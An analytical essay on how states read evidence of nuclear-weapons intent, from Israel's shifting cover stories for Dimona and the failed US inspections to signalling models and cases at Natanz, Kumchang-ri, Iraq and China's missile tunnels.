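Murat Williams, until then the second-ranking diplomat at the embassy in Tel Aviv, listed the Israeli answers in a one-page memorandum, *A Catalog of Replies Regarding the Reactor* (Williams, 1961). The table adds two answers from other documents.

| Date | Who asked or listened | What Israelis said the site was |
|---|---|---|
| About October 1959 | The head of the American aid mission | A military installation |
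| February, May or September 1960 | American officials in helicopters | A textile plant |
| August and September 1960 | American military attachés | A metallurgical research installation and, on one occasion, a meteorological one |
| November 1960 | Gomberg | An agricultural experiment station |
| Late November 1960 | Ambassador Ogden Reid | Part of a research programme and a new university |
| December 1960 | The Israeli parliament | A research reactor for peaceful purposes |

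The textile answer came from Addy Cohen, a finance ministry official who accompanied American visitors. In 2015, aged 87, he said that Reid's question had caught him unprepared and that he had improvised, thinking of an architect in his wife's family who really had designed a textile plant at Dimona. Yet in December 1960 he had told Williams that this "was our story at the time", which sounds more like an agreed line. The dates don't settle whether he improvised. Williams puts Reid's flight in September 1960 but records the same answer on a flight in May, and an embassy telegram puts it in February. If the answer was in use by the spring, Cohen can't have invented it for Reid in September, but he may have invented it on an earlier flight and repeated it.

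Israelis offered a defence at the time. JTA's *Construction Work on Israel's New Atomic Reactor is Kept No Secret* (1960), a news agency report from Beersheba, points out that busloads of workers drove to the site every morning and that the French staff had their own school in town. Its Israeli sources said that Americans had probably pointed at a real textile factory nearby, and that no government had asked about the reactor before 9 December. Williams's list contradicts the last claim, but the project does seem to have been open in Beersheba. Israel most wanted to mislead Washington, because American pressure on France could have ended the project.

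On 21 December 1960, Ben-Gurion admitted that Israel was building a reactor but denied that it was building nuclear weapons. According to JTA's *Ben-gurion Reports on New Atomic Reactor; Stresses Peaceful Purposes* (1960), he told parliament that the reactor would have a capacity of 24 megawatts, would serve agriculture, health and science, and would be open to foreign students when finished.

### From secrecy to a weapons purpose

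American analysts had reached their conclusion before he spoke. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Israeli Reactor Site* (1960), an internal report of 9 December, explains their reasoning. Bergmann had said that Israel was building a research reactor of 10 to 20 megawatts, but the analysts thought this too small to explain the heavy power lines, the security, the scale of the project and the size of the dome. They also could not identify a tall cylinder in the photographs. If it was an exhaust stack, the site probably held a 100-megawatt reactor of the kind France used to make plutonium, but if it was a water tank, a reactor closer to a power station was more likely. They thought the site would most likely produce about 30 kilograms of plutonium a year, with estimates ranging from 4 kilograms for a small research reactor to as much as 90 for the largest candidate.

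None of this ruled out electricity as the purpose, but the authors wrote that the secrecy pointed to weapon-grade plutonium whether or not the site also generated power. The government's formal assessment, a Special National Intelligence Estimate of 8 December, listed research, plutonium and electric power as possible purposes and judged that "plutonium production for weapons is at least one major purpose of this effort". It too treated the secrecy as strong evidence, along with the remote location.

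Size mattered less as evidence of intent at Dimona than it later did at Fordow. By the AEC's ratios, even the 24-megawatt reactor that Ben-Gurion described would have made 6 or 7 kilograms of plutonium a year, about one bomb's worth. Whether Israel was building a plant to separate the plutonium mattered more.

The Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, which brought together nuclear analysts from the various agencies, reported on 2 December that the project included a "plutonium separation plant". Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, describe this as the only known American intelligence report to say so without qualification. The committee gave no reason for its finding, so nobody can now tell whether it had direct evidence or guessed correctly.

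Eisenhower's advisers argued about the same point on 19 December. Thomas Gates, the defence secretary, said that the plant was not for peaceful uses. George Kistiakowsky, the president's science adviser, doubted this because it was unclear whether the site had a separation plant. John McCone, who had succeeded Strauss at the AEC, answered that his people believed it did, and that it would make no sense for the Israelis to do only part of the job. McCone turned out to be right, but his second argument is circular because it depends on the assumption that the job was to build a bomb.

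Ben-Gurion gave Reid an innocent explanation for the secrecy on 24 December. He said Arab states boycotted companies that dealt with Israel, and the suppliers wanted to stay anonymous. This is plausible, and it makes the secrecy weaker evidence of a weapons program, since a peaceful builder might also have hidden the reactor. But Israel had let an American company build the Soreq reactor in public. It had also asked the United States for a 10-megawatt heavy-water reactor in 1956, then dropped the request when Washington, concerned about the plutonium, insisted on strict safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting to keep nuclear material out of weapons. A government that only wanted research could have accepted those terms.

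The agencies were right to treat the disguise as evidence of weapons work, but the six different answers are hardly stronger evidence than one deliberate lie would have been. Once Israeli officials had a secret to protect, they were likely to meet each new question with a new evasion, and Addy Cohen's account suggests that some of them hadn't coordinated their answers.

The December estimate was less accurate about timing. It put Israel's first weapons-grade plutonium in 1963 or 1964, possibly 1962, but the real date was 1966.

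### What the administration did

American officials were angry in private. Lewis Jones, the State Department official in charge of the region, wrote of a widespread impression that "the Israelis have inexcusably duped us". Christian Herter, the secretary of state, showed the Israeli ambassador photographs of the reactor and asked for an explanation. He told a French diplomat the same day that the reactor was at least ten times as large as claimed.

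The government publicly "welcomed" Israel's assurance that it had no intention of producing nuclear weapons. On 31 December the State Department asked Israel further questions, including whether it could say unequivocally that it had no plans for such weapons. Ben-Gurion replied in early January that Israel had none, that friendly governments could visit, and that Israel would not accept IAEA inspection until the agency treated all reactors equally. American diplomats seem to have hinted that economic aid was at risk, but Jones worked to prevent a cutoff.

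The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not yet exist, so Israel had no duty under it to report the site. Its clearest obligation was to Norway, which had sold the heavy water on condition that Israel use it peacefully and accept inspection.

### Eight visits and a hidden plant

Washington settled on sending American scientists to inspect the site. Cohen and Burr (2025), in *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*, count eight visits between 1961 and 1969, seven of them after President Kennedy forced Israel to accept regular inspection in 1963. The scientists never saw the most important part of the site, a six-storey underground separation plant. Israeli staff spent weeks before each visit concealing it and camouflaging other equipment.

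Haaretz's *How a Standoff With the U.S. Almost Blew Up Israel's Nuclear Program* reports that the January 1964 inspection team spent only about eleven hours at Dimona and believed it had inspected every significant facility. *Dimona Inspection and Need to Implement Initiative to Prevent Nuclear Proliferation*, a memorandum for the White House, records that a team a year later had ten hours, wanted more, and still thought it had seen enough. Israel finished the separation plant that year.

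The inspectors did consider deception. In 1966 they acknowledged a "bare possibility" that the reactor had made about 3 kilograms of plutonium since the previous visit, and they recommended watching the whole country for a hidden plant. In April 1967 another team reported flatly that Dimona had no such plant, finished or under construction. About a month later Israel assembled two or three devices with plutonium cores from Dimona.

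A visit that finds nothing is informative only if it would probably have found a plant that was there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst put the chance of a hidden separation plant at 50 percent and Israel's chance of hiding one from a one-day visit at 80 percent. A clean visit should then lower the analyst's estimate only to about 44 percent. Further visits of the same kind would add even less, because a trick that worked once would probably work again. American intelligence changed its view much more than that. After the report of 2 December 1960, every known estimate until at least 1967 treated a separation plant as something Israel had yet to decide on.

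Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, met Israeli officials in January 1965 and told the embassy he was nearly certain Israel had begun a weapons project, according to the National Security Archive's *Duplicity and Self-Deception* (2020). In February 1967 Israeli informants said that the separation plant was finished or nearly so, and that a bomb could be six to eight weeks away. In *Nuclear Developments Israel* (1967), a memorandum of 9 March, the State Department's intelligence staff urged that the next inspection go ahead without delay. In a letter of the same date, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, the American ambassador, Walworth Barbour, welcomed a cautious reading of these reports and doubted that the reactor was running at full power.

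The Americans worried about a separation plant throughout, but they could infer nothing from Israel's decision to build it underground because the inspectors never found it. The assessments of December 1960 had relied mainly on the secrecy, the remote location and the scale of what the photographs showed. Burying a facility can count as evidence of intent only if a rival knows about it, and at Dimona it helped keep the plant hidden.

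### How much did it matter that the builder was Israel?

American analysts correctly concluded in 1960 that Israel's reactor was meant for weapons, but Israel's friendship with the United States affected what they thought the weapons would be for. The Christian Science Monitor's *CIA declassifies report on Israel's nukes* quotes the December estimate, in which analysts said they did not expect Israel to develop such weapons in order to start a nuclear war. The CIA's *Consequences of Israeli Acquisition of a Nuclear Capability* (1963) predicted that the main consequence would be damage to the Western position in the Arab world. A public quarrel over Dimona might have caused some of that damage by itself. Egypt viewed the reactor differently, and President Nasser declared that an Israeli weapons programme would mean war.

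Washington had other reasons for restraint that would have applied to many builders. Eisenhower had only weeks left in office and faced crises in Laos and Berlin, and the supplier was France, an American ally. Israel also had strong support inside the United States, a reason specific to Israel but one that had little to do with how dangerous its weapons would be.

Washington's responses to Israel and Iran were also more alike at first than they look. Kennedy was prepared to confront Israel hard over visits to its reactor, and the United States put pressure on Iran when it exposed Fordow in 2009. The two cases differ most in how the pressure ended. In 1969 President Nixon accepted Israel's nuclear status on condition that it stayed secret, whereas in 2025, almost sixteen years after exposing Fordow, the United States bombed Iran's plants. Friendship probably explains much of that difference,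 but Israel also had nuclear devices by 1969, and attacking a state that has the bomb is far more dangerous than attacking one that might build it.

Friendship with Israel may also have influenced what Washington believed after 1960. Trusting the inspectors' reports let officials avoid a fight with a friendly government, which gave them a reason to trust the reports a little too readily. But the inspectors were professionals who reported in good faith that they had found nothing, and an official with no fondness for Israel might well have believed them too.

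## Does the cost of burial reveal the builder's purpose?

Economists have studied costly signalling since the 1970s, and in their models a high price is not enough to make an act reveal the purpose behind it. People who see a buried plant as a sign of hostile intent often make this kind of inference from cost. They argue that tunnelling into a mountain is slow and expensive, so a government that pays for it must be protecting something worth more than reactor fuel.

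### A diploma as a signal

The idea comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which considers an employer who cannot tell in advance which applicants will work well. In the paper's worked example, some applicants produce work worth 1 and the rest produce work worth 2. Anyone can buy education, which does not raise productivity in this example. An amount y of education costs a less productive applicant y and a more productive one y/2, counting time and effort as well as fees.

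Suppose the employer pays 2 to everyone with at least a certain amount of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else. Applicants will buy either exactly y* or none, because any other amount adds cost without raising pay. Less productive applicants will buy none if 2 − y* is less than 1, that is, if y* is above 1. More productive applicants will buy y* if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, that is, if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. At 1.5, for example, buying the education would leave a less productive applicant with 0.5 instead of 1, and a more productive one with 1.25 instead of 1. The employer judges every applicant correctly, even though the education makes no one more productive.

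The two types behave differently because the act is worthwhile for only one of them. In Spence's model, education could not be informative if it cost both groups the same, however high the cost. A hostile and a peaceful builder would pay about the same for the same tunnel, so if burial distinguishes them, it must be because protection is worth more to one than to the other.

The two groups can also make the same choice, which is called pooling. Suppose the groups are of equal size, so that the average applicant is worth 1.5, and the employer pays that to anyone without education. If the top wage of 2 still requires 1.5 units, even the more productive applicants do better by not studying, so nobody studies. Alternatively, the employer may pay 1 to people without education and 1.5 to people with at least 0.4 units. Everybody then studies, and the employer can't tell the groups apart. When nobody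 studies, the employer also never meets an educated applicant, so he never finds out whether his beliefs about such people were right.

Spence added that education can be useful in practice, but if it raises productivity enough relative to its cost, everyone will get a lot of it and it may stop working as a signal. Tunnels have the same weakness as signals because they protect well against bombs.

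### Costly threats between states

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the American political scientist James Fearon applied the idea to governments that threaten one another. He distinguished two ways of making a threat believable. A government can sink costs by spending money up front in a way that does not affect its later choice between fighting and giving way. Or it can tie its hands, for instance with a public promise, so that it suffers later if it backs down when challenged. In Fearon's models, no leader bluffs with either kind of signal. Leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this brings a greater risk of war.

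In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) works through a crisis with sunk costs. A challenger is either tough, meaning that he would rather fight than back down, or weak, and the defender doesn't know which. Making the defender give way is worth 10 to the challenger, and leaving things alone is worth 0. Escalating, by mobilising troops for example, costs a tough challenger 5 and a weak one 11. A weak challenger would lose 1 by escalating even if the defender gave way at once, so only tough challengers escalate. The defender, knowing this, gives way to them.

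If escalation reduces the weak challenger's payoff by only 7, a successful bluff earns him 3, and escalation no longer cleanly separates weak challengers from tough ones. Suppose the defender initially sees a 30 percent chance that the challenger is tough. By Slantchev's formula, about one weak challenger in nine then bluffs, and a defender who sees an escalation raises the estimate to 80 percent. So a costly act can be quite informative even when some weak actors also take it.

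Slantchev also stresses that money already spent should not influence what a rational government does next. A weak challenger who has paid to escalate would still rather back down than fight. The defender learns only from the challenger's willingness to pay.

### Four kinds of cost

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) notes that Fearon's two kinds of signal differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. Treating these differences separately gives four combinations.

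| | Cost is fixed | Cost depends on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
| Sender pays now | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| Sender pays later | Installment cost | Tied hands |

Installment costs are fixed payments that the sender will make in the future. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country, where construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost. Reducible costs are payments that the sender has already made but can offset by carrying out the threat. A government that builds bomb shelters has spent the money whether or not war comes, but if it does, the shelters offset some of the cost by saving its people's lives.

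Burial is mainly a reducible cost, though the pumps, ventilation and repairs a tunnel needs after excavation are installment costs. It is not a pure sunk cost in Fearon's sense, because a buried plant is more likely to survive an attack, and this changes how much the builder would lose in a confrontation. *Signaling or Safeguarding*, a dissertation on crisis bargaining, makes a similar point about the usual examples of sunk costs, such as mobilisation, which are also investments in being ready for war. Burial differs from Quek's shelters in that the builder of a nuclear plant gets its money's worth when somebody else attacks, whether or not it has threatened anyone.

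Some strategists have treated shelters as evidence of intent, much as others have treated tunnels. Quek reports that Carl Spaatz, an American air force general, thought a Soviet programme of civilian shelters could be among the most significant indicators of Soviet intentions. He also cites the 1961 Berlin crisis, when President Kennedy announced more military spending, a civil defence programme and plans for fallout shelters. Robert Jervis thought these gestures cheap and of little military use, but the historian John Lewis Gaddis believed they went further than the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had expected. If so, they may have shown that Kennedy was prepared to run risks over Berlin, though they didn't show why he cared about the city, which was already public knowledge.

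### Do people respond to costly signals?

Quek tested the four kinds of signal on 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over territory. The text then gave the cost of the threat to X, on a scale from 0 (costless) to 10 (extremely costly), and described the kind of cost. Participants rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). These are the average ratings.

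| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For sunk costs and tied hands, only the high-cost signal raised the rating. The low-cost signal scored slightly lower than the cost-free one, but the difference was not statistically significant. This pattern fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may suggest a lack of resolve. Installment costs had a weak effect, and the difference between the cost-free and high-cost versions was not statistically significant. Each increase in reducible costs raised the rating, perhaps because participants could see that X would recover its money by fighting.

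At a cost of 0, all four versions describe the same situation, yet their ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. That spread is larger than most of the effects in the table, so the wording alone must have influenced people a good deal. Comparisons within a row are therefore safer than comparisons between rows.

A bigger obstacle to applying the results to tunnels is that participants knew what X was threatening to do and only had to judge whether X meant it. An observer of a tunnel has no such statement and must work out what the builder wants. Even if burial is a strong signal of resolve, the government may only be determined to keep a fuel plant running.

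Other experiments give mixed results on whether people draw the inferences that theorists expect. In Quek's earlier games, published as *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016), players with a high stake were more likely to pay for a sunk-cost signal, as theory predicts, but their opponents were no more likely to give way after seeing one. In *Tying Hands Sinking Costs and Leader Attributes*, a survey experiment on members of Israel's parliament, both sunk-cost and hand-tying signals affected judgements of resolve. In *Quick on the Draw*, an experiment on the American public, respondents saw even a small mobilisation as a credible sign of hostility but doubted that withdrawing a large force was a friendly act. If leaders share that bias, they may read a tunnel as hostile whether or not a peaceful state would also have built it.

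### When does digging pay?

A simple model shows when it does. Let q be the chance that an attacker destroys a site on the surface, and r the chance that an attacker destroys the same site under rock. Let V be the value of the site to its builder and c the extra cost of burying it, in the same units. A builder who stays on the surface expects to lose qV. A builder who digs expects to lose rV and also pays c. Digging therefore pays when

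(q − r)V > c

The term q − r measures how much safety the rock adds. It is large when an attack is likely and the rock would stop the bombs, and small when either condition fails.

Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that a site is worth 100 to a hostile builder, who wants a weapon from it, and 30 to a peaceful builder, and that burial costs either builder 5.

| q − r | Worth of burial to a hostile builder | Worth of burial to a peaceful builder | Who digs |
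|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3 | 0.9 | Neither |
| 0.1 | 10 | 3 | Only the hostile builder |
| 0.4 | 40 | 12 | Both |

The hostile builder digs once q − r passes 5/100, or 0.05, and the peaceful builder digs once it passes 5/30, or about 0.17. A tunnel identifies a hostile builder only between those two values. Outside that range, both build on the surface when there is little danger and underground when there is a lot.

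Threats of attack therefore weaken burial as evidence of hostile intent. A government that talks openly of bombing its rivals' nuclear plants raises q for all of them, which leads the builders of peaceful plants to bury them too. Even Iran's critics could not dismiss the threats it faced before 2009. If those threats took Iran past the upper limit, an observer could have learned very little from Fordow being underground.

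Depth might still reveal the builder's purpose where burial alone does not. Spence pointed out that education can fail as a signal if it is available only in a few widely spaced amounts, because each may be too small or too expensive to distinguish one group from another. Tunnels, however, can be dug to many depths. Suppose an attacker has a 50 percent chance of destroying a surface site, 20 percent for a shallow hall that costs 5, and 5 percent for a deep one that costs 15. The deep hall costs 10 more than the shallow one and cuts the risk by a further 15 points. That extra safety is worth 15 to the hostile builder, who goes deep, but only 4.5 to the peaceful one, who stops at the shallow hall.

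This is a better argument for suspecting a very deep site than burial alone, but an observer has to know what the intermediate options were and what they cost. Some builders also have no cheap shallow option. Iran put its main plant at Natanz under much less cover than Fordow. The same government built both, so a contrast between hostile and peaceful governments can't explain the difference in depth. Iran may have grown more afraid of attack, or Fordow may have had a purpose that made the smaller plant more valuable.

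### From the model to a probability

Peaceful builders don't all value their sites equally, so they would not all start digging at the same level of danger. Suppose their values are spread evenly from 0 to 60, with an average of 30, while every hostile builder still values the site at 100. As danger rises, more peaceful builders find burial worthwhile. The share of them who dig is the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which Bayes's rule converts into a probability that the builder is hostile.

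Take an observer who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a certain builder is hostile. If every hostile builder digs and one peaceful builder in five does, the chance that a digger is hostile is

0.3 × 1 ÷ (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.3 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 0.68

If four peaceful builders in five dig, the chance is 0.3 ÷ 0.86, or about 0.35.

| q − r | Peaceful builders who dig | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a digger is hostile |
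|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | None | Unlimited | 100% |
| 0.104 | 20% | 5 | 68% |
| 0.2 | 58% | 1.7 | 42% |
| 0.417 | 80% | 1.25 | 35% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 1.1 | 32% |

As q − r increases, the evidence weakens fastest at first, and once q − r exceeds about 0.15, a tunnel no longer makes hostility more likely than not. An observer could easily misjudge q − r by that much, because it depends on the builder's private estimates of how likely an attack is and how well the rock would hold. Two honest analysts could therefore agree on the photographs and the cost of the digging but disagree about whether the tunnel is strong evidence of hostility or almost none.

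The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. If the initial estimate of hostility is 5 percent instead of 30, a likelihood ratio of 5 raises it only to about 21 percent. An analyst who says that burial proves a weapons purpose may be relying mostly on a belief about that government formed for other reasons.

### A valuable site need not be a weapons site

A builder who pays for burial shows that the site's survival is worth at least a certain amount to them. If burial costs 5 and raises the chance of survival by 0.1 (q − r), that amount is 50. The payment does not show why the site is valuable. An observer who concludes that the builder wants a weapon is also assuming that only a weapon could make such a site worth 50.

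For nuclear plants that assumption is doubtful. A government may have staked its prestige on enrichment, told its public that foreigners have no right to stop it, and spent years assembling machines that sanctions make hard to replace. Spence mentioned in passing that education can bring returns besides the wage, such as status, which also belong in the calculation. Prestige likewise belongs in the value of a plant. If it raises the peaceful builder's V from 30 to 80, that builder digs once q − r passes 0.0625. The hostile builder still starts at 0.05, so a tunnel identifies a hostile builder only in the narrow range between those two values.

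A hostile builder could also place less value on a facility than it seems. A government that spreads its weapons work over ten small workshops loses little when a bomb hits one of them, so it may not bury any. V is high when a programme depends on one site it cannot replace. Many weapons programmes have such a site, but so does a country with a single fuel plant.

Hiding complicates the comparison further, because it is a substitute for digging. An attacker can only bomb a secret site after finding it. If a hostile builder expects rivals to have a one-in-ten chance of finding the site, a q − r of 0.4 shrinks to 0.04, and burial is worth only 4 to a builder who values the site at 100, which is less than it costs. For a peaceful builder who has declared the site to inspectors, q − r stays at 0.4, so burial is worth 12 and the builder digs. The hostile builder has another reason not to dig,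 because the heaps of rock outside a tunnel make the site easier to find.

In that situation, a tunnel is evidence against hostile intent. If half of the hostile builders hid without digging and four in five peaceful builders dug, finding a tunnel would lower an observer's estimate of the probability that the builder is hostile from 30 percent to about 21 percent. A hostile builder would both dig and hide only if it thought discovery fairly likely. Albright and Brannan attributed this reasoning to Iran when they argued that Fordow's depth would let the facility keep working after it was exposed.

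### The builder who does not want to be believed

In Slantchev's crisis model, a tough challenger wants the defender to know that he is tough, because the defender will then give way. In Spence's job market model, a productive applicant wants the employer to notice the diploma. Weak challengers and unproductive applicants would like to pass as tough or productive, but the cost of the signal stops them. With burial, the incentives are reversed. A hostile builder gains nothing when rivals work out its purpose, and may lose the site. It is therefore the hostile builder that has a motive to disguise itself, which it could do by staying on the surface.

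At a q − r of 0.4, burial is worth 40 to the hostile builder and costs 5, so staying on the surface to look peaceful would mean giving up a net gain of 35. A peaceful builder would give up only 7. If the suspicion raised by digging led to a penalty between 7 and 35, for example through sanctions, the peaceful builder would stay on the surface and the hostile one would still dig. Tunnels would then be evidence of hostile intent again, even in a dangerous region. But this works only if rivals can be trusted to spare a builder that stays on the surface, because a government that expects an air raid either way has no reason to leave its plant exposed.

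If the penalty for digging were above 35, nobody would dig. Rivals could then go on believing that only a hostile state would use a tunnel, because there would be no tunnels to test that belief. They would be like Spence's employer who never meets an educated applicant.

The cost of burial can separate one kind of builder from another just as well when the builder is thinking only about protection from bombs and not about who is watching. Spence made a similar point about education, remarking that people who invest in it need not think of themselves as signalling. A government that digs in secret isn't addressing anyone. In Jervis's terms, its tunnel is closer to an index than to a signal, because it reveals something whether or not the builder wants it to. The term doesn't fit perfectly, because a government can choose not to dig. Spence, who borrowed the term from Jervis, used "index" for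 traits that a person cannot change, such as age.

An observer can trust the evidence less if the builder expected it to be seen. Such a builder may exaggerate the depth of a hall, or put something harmless underground so that tunnels in general look innocent. A tunnel that the builder tried to keep secret is therefore more reliable evidence of how much the builder values the site, though it still doesn't show why.

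### Threats follow suspicion

So far, q − r has been the same for both types, but rivals threaten the governments they already suspect. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, while nobody talks of bombing Japan's enrichment plant. Suspicion therefore affects who digs, and this can make tunnels look like far stronger evidence of hostile intent than they are.

Suppose rivals suspect 20 of 100 builders of hostile intent. Ten of the suspects are hostile, and so are four of the other 80 builders. Rivals threaten the suspects, so all 20 of them dig, and nobody else does. Ten of the 14 hostile builders have then dug, compared with 10 of the 86 peaceful ones. That likelihood ratio of about six would look like strong evidence that burial indicates hostile intent.

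But a rival that saw a suspect digging would have learned nothing about its intent, because half the suspects were hostile before the digging began and half of those with tunnels are hostile. The ratio of six reflects only what the rival already knew when it drew up its list of suspects. If the rival starts from 50 percent because the builder is a suspect, then multiplies the odds by six because of the tunnel, it counts the same suspicion twice and wrongly arrives at 86 percent.

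The right comparison is between hostile and peaceful builders under the same degree of threat. Among suspects who all expect to be bombed, the hostile ones are probably not much more likely to bury their facilities deeply than the peaceful ones. Digging that started before anyone had threatened the builder is stronger evidence of hostile intent, because a hostile builder can foresee that its plans will invite air raids, while a peaceful one has less reason to start early.

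## How often were buried sites what rivals feared?

Real cases would give a better estimate of the likelihood ratio than invented numbers, but too few suspicions about underground sites have been settled. Of four well-documented cases in which governments or analysts inferred weapons from something underground, only Natanz turned out to hold the kind of plant they feared.

### Natanz, 2002

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security then bought commercial satellite images and, the Arms Control Association reports, concluded only that Natanz "possibly has a uranium enrichment plant".

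The US State Department was less cautious. On 13 December its spokesman, Richard Boucher, described satellite images of a service road, several small structures and perhaps three large ones, all below ground level and some already covered with earth. Iran, he told reporters, "clearly intended to harden and bury that facility" and had probably never meant to declare it as part of a peaceful programme. The transcript in Iran Watch's *Briefing by Spokesperson Richard Boucher on Developments in Iran’s Nuclear Program (Excerpts)* (2002) also records his economic argument that Iran burned off more energy each year as natural gas than its planned reactors would supply. He added that Iran had just postponed a visit by the head of the IAEA until February.

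Boucher was right about what the plant was. In February 2003 Iran acknowledged that it was building a centrifuge plant at Natanz, and it later admitted to 18 years of secret centrifuge work that violated its agreement with the IAEA, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Inspectors also found traces of weapons-grade uranium there, but in 2005 the IAEA judged that most of the highly enriched particles had probably arrived on imported centrifuge parts.

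His inference about purpose is harder to check. The archive that Israel seized in 2018 supports the view that Iran had a weapons plan in those years, but it places the weapons-grade enrichment at the site that became Fordow, not at Natanz, which became Iran's main declared plant. Iran might have kept Natanz secret if nobody had exposed it, but under the older reporting rule, which still applied in 2002, it did not yet have to declare the plant.

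### Kumchang-ri, 1998 to 1999

Under the 1994 Agreed Framework with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. In August 1998 the New York Times reported that American agencies had found a huge underground complex and believed it was the centrepiece of an effort to revive the programme (Nautilus Institute, *NAPSNet Daily Report 17 August, 1998*, 1998). The Los Angeles Times' *15,000 North Koreans Working on Nuclear Project, Analysts Say* reported that analysts thought about 15,000 people were working there on a reactor or a reprocessing plant, which would take two to six years to finish.

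NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* lists several of their reasons. The amount of excavated soil suggested a space big enough for either kind of plant. Dams and a pipeline could have cooled a reactor. The same military construction crew had built Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear centre. CBS News' *The Last Front Of The Cold War* reported that Charles Kartman, the American envoy, spoke of "compelling evidence" that the site was for nuclear-related work.

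Other officials doubted from the start that the tunnels were nuclear. A week after the first story, the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 24 August, 1998* (1998) carried reports that nobody had hard information linking them to a specific nuclear facility. One source said Defense Intelligence Agency experts leaned towards an industrial or military purpose unconnected with the nuclear programme. Quinones, a former North Korea desk officer at the State Department who had travelled widely in the country, wrote in *North Korea’s Underground Construction* that he had seen North Korea put all sorts of things underground, and he urged Washington to demand an inspection before drawing conclusions.

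North Korea first asked for $300 million to let Americans in. It dropped the demand in March 1999, and the United States agreed to provide a pilot potato-growing project. On 17 May, the day before the inspection team's trip began, Washington announced 400,000 tons of food aid, bringing the year's total to 600,000 tons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang* reports that the administration insisted the food was purely humanitarian. NTI says North Korea accepted food worth about $300 million in place of the cash. Both accounts may be partly true. The United States had given 500,000 tons in 1998, so much of the food might have come anyway, but the timing strongly suggests a link to the inspection.

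Fourteen Americans inspected the site from 20 to 22 May. They measured and filmed every underground area, crossing the complex several times by routes they chose themselves. The State Department's findings, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), describe a large tunnel complex that was still mostly bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Kumchangni*, the team concluded that the tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a plutonium reactor and not well designed for reprocessing, though North Korea could adapt them with substantial changes. *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) reports that a second team found the site unchanged a year later.

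Sceptics suspected that North Korea had removed equipment beforehand, because satellite images had shown more vehicles and people at the site. That might explain why the tunnels were empty, but not their dimensions. Nobody outside North Korea has established what the tunnels were for. The North Koreans said at first that they stored food there. A defector later claimed that the site ventilated a uranium mill some 30 kilometres away. The American visits did not test this claim.

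### Iraq before the 2003 war

In Iraq, analysts mostly had no known tunnel to assess. American intelligence agencies judged in October 2002 that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and probably held up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. UN inspectors returned the next month and did not find the weapons. One explanation was that Iraq had hidden them. That December, a U.S. Department of Defense (2002) press digest included the headline "Iraq's Hidden Weapons 'Are Likely Underground'".

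In December 2001 the New York Times published the account of one defector, Adnan Ihsan Saeed al-Haideri, who said he was a civil engineer and claimed to have worked on secret weapons facilities in underground wells, in private villas and beneath a hospital in Baghdad. Knight Ridder, an American newspaper group, reported in 2004 that he had gone back to Iraq with American officials and could not identify any weapons sites.

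The Iraq Survey Group, the task force that searched the country after the invasion, made the most thorough check in any of these cases because it didn't need an Iraqi government's permission. Charles Duelfer, the CIA's adviser to the group, told the Senate in October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War. The Arms Control Association notes that his conclusions largely confirmed earlier findings.

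In Iraq, many officials already believed the weapons existed and inferred hiding places from the failure to find them, whereas at Natanz and Kumchang-ri people saw digging and inferred its purpose. A search that finds nothing should make an observer at least slightly less confident, as the visits to Dimona should have done. An observer who treats each empty building as a sign of better hiding elsewhere will never lose confidence.

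### China's missile tunnels, 2011

In December 2009, China disclosed that it had built about 5,000 kilometres (3,000 miles) of tunnels since 1985. The Second Artillery, which controlled its land-based missiles, used them. Phillip Karber, a Georgetown University professor and former Pentagon official, had been studying the tunnels with his students, who used satellite images, Chinese military writings and two television dramas that the missile force had produced.

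Karber explained the arithmetic in a Talk of the Nation interview, *Team Ignites Debate Over China's Nuclear Tunnels* (2011). Chinese military writings called for about a mile between missiles, so 3,000 miles of tunnel would hold 3,000 missiles. He insisted that he did not know how many warheads China had, and he thought many of the missiles might be reloads. But the study raised the possibility of 3,000 warheads, and newspapers put the number in their headlines. According to Kulacki's *More on the Chinese Warhead Issue* (2011), it was 10 to 15 times most estimates.

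Dividing the length of the tunnels by the spacing between missiles gives the most missiles the tunnels could hold. The actual number can be far smaller when a government uses spare space to protect its weapons. In the late 1970s the United States planned to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters, so that an attacker would have to hit every shelter. An observer who assumed that each shelter held a missile would have overcounted by a factor of 23.

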